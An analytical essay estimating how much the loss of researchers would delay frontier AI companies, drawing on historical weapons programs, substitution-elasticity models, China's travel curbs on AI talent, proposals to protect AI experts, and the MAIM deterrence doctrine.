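Large AI companies have kept releasing competitive models after senior researchers left, but none of them has lost a large part of its research staff at once. We can estimate how much such a loss would delay AI development by comparing AI companies with the weapons programs and then using economists' models of AI research.

### AI companies and weapons programs compared

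| Condition | Where a loss did the most harm | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained successors | Few Egyptians could replace the German rocket engineers | Hundreds of researchers at the largest companies, but perhaps a few dozen who make the main decisions |
| Written records | Fogbank's makers left few | Code, weights and documents preserve most methods, but often omit the failures |
| Alternatives | Iraq had no second designer for its supergun | Several companies know similar methods and can often rediscover new ones within months |
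| Money | Egypt ran short of foreign currency | The largest companies can offer recruits millions of dollars |
| What sets the pace | People, once a country has its bomb fuel | Researchers and computing power together |

The biggest difference between AI research and bomb design is how much of the work is recorded. Much of an AI researcher's work ends up as code that a successor can run, whereas one American bomb designer tried and failed to write down everything he knew in a classified textbook. The successor can also try a change on a small model and soon see whether it helped, while a bomb designer could fully test an idea only by exploding a device.

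Alternatives protect the field better than they protect a single company. After Character.AI lost its founders, it gave up building leading models and used other companies' models instead, much as Egypt replaced its German-designed rockets with Soviet missiles.

A country can produce bomb fuel and design the weapon at the same time. AI research is harder to separate this way, because almost every experiment needs both chips and people to decide what to run on them. Losing researchers therefore slows the work immediately, but it also leaves more computing power for each one who stays.

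### The delay when computing power stays the same

Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of *effective research labor*, which is the total work of the research staff, with more productive people counted more heavily. If the company's computing power does not change, a year's worth of progress takes:

12 ÷ √(share of effective labor that remains) months

If a company loses 5 percent of its research labor, work that would have taken 12 months takes about 12.3, a delay of nine or ten days. If it loses 20 percent, the work takes about 13.4 months, a delay of six weeks. The delay is proportionally smaller than the loss because the company can drop its least promising projects first and give their chips to the others.

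Effective labor can be very different from headcount. German universities dismissed 15 percent of their physicists after 1933, but those physicists had received 64 percent of the citations to German physics. The formula turns 12 months into 13 for a 15 percent loss and into 20 for a 64 percent loss. Citations are a poor measure of who can train a large model, so an AI company's loss of effective labor could be anywhere from its share of staff lost to something much higher.

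The formula also treats research talent as a single quantity that can be added up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticizes this assumption because it implies that enough first-year students could do better research than a leading scientist. If a company loses the only person who can diagnose a failing training run, the remaining 99 percent of its labor may not help until someone else learns to do it.

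Growth in computing power and staff shortens the delay from losing researchers. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a laboratory's computing power quadruples each year, and its research speed doubles because speed rises with the square root of research compute. A company that lost 20 percent of its labor at the start of the year would then finish the year's planned progress in 13.0 months, compared with 13.4 without that growth. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, a company that lost 20 percent of its people would regain its old size in about three months, although the new staff would need time to learn the work.

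### How far computing power can replace people

The square root formula is only one possible assumption. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*. An elasticity of zero means the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, as with trucks and drivers, where a company that loses a driver has to park a truck. Above 1, the inputs replace each other easily. The square root formula has an elasticity of exactly 1, which *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also assumes for scientists and compute.

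*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. The estimate is 2.58, meaning that a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with 2.58 percent more compute per employee. This suggests that companies can replace people with chips quite easily.

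A second version of their model gave almost the opposite result. It counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest model, and these experiments become more expensive as models grow. The estimate was then −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that people and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and their headcounts included sales and operations staff. They also assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training. Their elasticity estimate for large experiments depends heavily on that assumption.

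To see how much the disagreement matters, we can put different elasticities into the same calculation. Measuring compute and labor as fractions of their level before the loss, and giving them equal weight, research output is:

(½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

At an elasticity of 1, this becomes the square root formula. The table gives the months needed to make what would have been 12 months of progress. The last two rows keep the elasticity at 1 and change the weight on labor.

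| Assumption | 5% of labor lost | 20% lost | 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy substitutes (elasticity 2.58) | 12.3 | 13.4 | 16.4 |
| Square root (elasticity 1) | 12.3 | 13.4 | 17.0 |
| Poor substitutes (elasticity 0.61) | 12.3 | 13.5 | 17.6 |
| Fixed proportions (elasticity 0) | 12.6 | 15.0 | 24.0 |
| Labor has a weight of 0.7 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Labor has a weight of 0.3 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 14.8 |

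The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute has little effect on the delay from losing up to 20 percent of researchers, unless it is close to zero. An elasticity of 0.61, from an Epoch AI model that Tadepalli also uses, gives nearly the same delay as 2.58. Even if compute could not replace researchers at all, a 20 percent loss would delay a year's work by three months. That figure assumes the company had exactly as many researchers as its chips could keep busy. If it had more, the first departures would cause no delay.

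The weight on labor matters more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, because wages make up about 70 percent of American research and development spending. This weight is probably too high for AI, since leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers. Some of this compute trains final models or serves customers, so the right weight for research alone is uncertain.

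Under each of these assumptions, losing a few percent of its labor delays a company by at most a few weeks. A company would have to lose at least half its effective labor, or a skill that nobody else there has, to be delayed by a year or more.

### Whether AI systems can replace lost researchers

AI agents already do some of the work a departing researcher leaves behind, but outsiders cannot tell how much. Tadepalli notes that AI companies say AI has sped up their research, but that each publishes different statistics. Favaro and Wright (2026) sorted Anthropic's model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each. They published only overall shares, as Tadepalli points out, so outsiders cannot see which skills Anthropic would still lack if researchers left.

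AI's research judgment may improve with more compute. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgment about experiments, found that Claude Opus 5.0 achieved larger gains when it did more reasoning during a research run. If that continues to hold, a company that loses people with good judgment could make up for some of the loss by buying more chips.

AI can make the remaining researchers more productive without replacing the lost ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and roughly 4 times in an Anthropic report. If AI doubles everyone's output and a company then loses 20 percent of its researchers, it still produces more than it did before it had AI, but it loses the same proportion of its output as it would have without AI. AI reduces the delay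 only to the extent that the company can give agents the missing researchers' work.

AI could even make a company more sensitive to losing people. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that all have to get done, and AI can perform some share of them. If AI labor were unlimited, the tasks that only people can do would hold up everything else, and the most research a company could produce would be:

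human labor × (1 − share of tasks that AI can do)^(−1 ÷ (1 − elasticity))

With half of the tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.61, this limit is about 5.9 times what the same people could produce alone. But the limit is proportional to human labor, so losing 20 percent of the people lowers it by 20 percent. A year's progress then takes 15 months, compared with 13.4 months if progress were proportional to the square root of labor. The company is still far better off than it would be without AI, but its progress depends more on each remaining person.

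That would change if AI could do nearly everything. Tadepalli estimates that each time AI doubles the length of the tasks it can complete, it takes over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. At the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, two doublings would take just under nine months and leave about 16 percent of the work that only people can do today. Tadepalli based the estimate on 96 software and research tasks and assumed that a task's difficulty depends only on its length.

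If AI systems became as good as expert researchers, the number of human researchers would hardly limit research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that the computing power OpenAI uses to run models could then do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers. The estimate assumes that the systems cost about as much to run as today's and that OpenAI stops using the chips to serve customers. The people whose loss would still matter are those who decide what the systems should work on and check whether the results are safe.

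### China's travel limits

Governments do not seem to expect AI to replace their researchers soon. China requires top AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before each foreign trip, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The rule covers founders, researchers and executives, but nobody outside the government knows exactly how officials choose them (Nusca, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, 2026). Academics and managers of state-owned companies have faced similar limits for years.

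The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that some researchers have had to hand their passports to their employers, who say the researchers' work may give them access to state or commercial secrets. Sometimes this is company policy and sometimes it is government guidance. In September 2026 officials began telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site citing a Bloomberg report, adds that this is not a blanket ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family.

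A published law also allows China to stop people from leaving, but it is narrower. Since September 15, 2026, the government can bar citizens from leaving if they break its technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026)). Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers in China, stress that officials may not impose this ban merely because of a person's occupation or employer. Officials must give written notice of the facts, the legal basis and the available remedies, except in cases involving national security or a criminal investigation. The law sets no fixed length for the ban. By early November, the consultancy TIMEWELL (2026) had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the ban.

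The informal limits therefore go further than the law, since they cover people who have broken no rule. The Next Web describes the passport requirement as an exit ban without judicial review. Chinese officials reportedly fear leaks, purchases of Chinese technology by American companies, and the detention of executives as bargaining chips. Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore, increased the concern. In April 2026 China ordered the deal undone and barred the co-founders from leaving.

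Travel limits can stop a researcher from joining a rival, which would hurt his company more than if he changed careers. But they may also encourage people to leave sooner, before they are successful enough to lose their passports. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites Bloomberg's conclusion that specialists with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or emigrate. The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, so China may be taking this risk to stop an outflow that was already shrinking.

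The United States held Qian Xuesen for five years to keep him from helping a rival, but China still put him in charge of its missile research when he returned. In *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (2025), the law scholar Frazier discusses a similar approach to AI researchers, without endorsing it. He notes that about 50 of DeepSeek's roughly 200 researchers had spent time at American institutions, and reasons that the United States could have delayed the company by impeding their return. Under the square root formula, a company that lost a quarter of its labor would need 13.9 months to make a year's progress. The delay might have been smaller, since a faulty publication catalog probably overstated DeepSeek's foreign ties, or larger if the 50 included people with skills that nobody else had.

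### Proposals to protect AI experts

Frazier's main concern is the physical safety of researchers. He argues that the United States protects its chips, data, algorithms and energy supply from foreign interference but has no clear strategy for protecting the people. Most of his precedents involve nuclear scientists, and he cites no case in which a state killed somebody for working on AI. Any claim that a state has done so should count as unproven without an official finding. Even the AI researcher who died in Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025 may have died by accident.

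He offers three options:

- a voluntary program modeled on witness protection, with guards and, if the danger is great enough, relocation;
- subsidies for AI companies that improve their employees' security;
- arrangements for companies to share warnings about threats with the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security.

Frazier estimates that protecting a witness costs a little more than $80,000 a year. Guarding researchers who keep their names and jobs would cost more. Even at ten times that price, protecting 500 people would cost $400 million a year, which is small compared with the budgets of the companies that employ them. Frazier leaves open which companies and people should qualify.

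Money is probably a smaller problem than trust. Researchers would have to tell the government about their travel plans and worrying messages, and trust it not to use this information against them. Frazier cites Nikolai Vavilov as a warning. He was a leading Soviet geneticist whose government monitored him for years and arrested him in 1940. China's limits show how easily protection and control can overlap, since a state that guards its experts also learns where they go. Frazier therefore wants participation to be voluntary, and wants independent civil liberties experts to help design the program.

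He also wants governments to clarify when the law of war protects AI experts as civilians. It is unclear whether an engineer takes a direct part in hostilities if their company sells the same model to hospitals and an army. A clearer rule would make it harder for a state to justify an attack on such a person after the fact.

Fear could delay a company more than the loss of the people attacked. Frazier imagines that after an attack on a few experts, others would stay away from work, leave the field or move to a country that protected them better. By the square root formula, losing five people from a staff of 500 would delay a company by less than two days a year. If another 95 quit out of fear, the company would have lost 20 percent of its staff and the delay would be six weeks a year. Security that reassures the rest of the staff may therefore matter more to a company's schedule than protecting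 its best-known scientists.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for restraining a rival's AI program focuses on machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no major power will let another gain a monopoly on *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that fell behind would fear domination if its rival controlled the system and catastrophe if the rival could not control it, so it would sabotage the project before completion. Because every state can expect this, none should attempt such a monopoly. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

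Their example of an escalation ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states agree on the steps in advance, build data centers far from cities, and accept inspections that could distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

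None of the rungs is an attack on scientists. The authors discuss people as sources of information and as insiders who might help with sabotage, and they expect states to collect intelligence on the professional activities of AI developers' staff. They focus on machines because they think compute is the main driver of AI progress. They report a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests.

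Critics reply that the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A nuclear launch is hard to miss, but no visible event marks the moment when an AI project becomes dangerous, so a state might strike too early or too late. A rival could hide its work or spread it over many sites. The victim might also treat an attack on its data centers as an act of war and retaliate, which the arrangement is supposed to prevent.

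Sabotage also leaves the know-how in place. After the bombing of Osirak, Iraq put a physicist it had jailed in charge of a much larger secret program. An AI company that lost its data centers would still have its researchers and probably copies of its code, and could resume work once it found other chips. MAIM can therefore buy time for negotiation but cannot permanently keep a determined state from building the system. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, does not expect the standoff to last for decades.

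### What protection costs

Secrecy and tight security slow the researchers they protect. If new rules make everyone on the staff 5 percent less productive, the square root formula implies that each year's progress is delayed by about 0.3 months, the same as losing 5 percent of the labor. If the rules also eliminate a one-in-ten yearly risk of losing 20 percent of the labor, which would cause a 1.4-month delay, they save 0.14 months a year on average. The rules then cause about twice as much delay as they prevent. Security can still be worth having to keep people safe or to stop rivals from stealing weights, but it doesn't reduce delay overall unless the risk is high or the rules are light.

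The rules can also make each loss more damaging. A company that divides its insights into compartments, as RAND recommends, may need to train a deputy inside each one.

Screening researchers by nationality would cause a much longer delay. Hendrycks and colleagues write that at most American AI companies, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals, and that many other employees would struggle to get a security clearance. If a company dismissed 20 percent of its researchers through such screening, the formula gives a delay of 1.4 months in a year, not counting the effects of what they did next. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that such a purge would drive talented researchers abroad. Some of the scientists whom Germany dismissed in 1933 went on to help its enemies build the atomic bomb.

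The paper therefore recommends security strong enough to stop terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, but not the intelligence services of a superpower. The measures include programs to detect insider threats, better background checks and limits on who can access a model's weights. It also recommends that the United States make immigration easier for AI scientists, which would give US companies more people able to take over when a colleague leaves.
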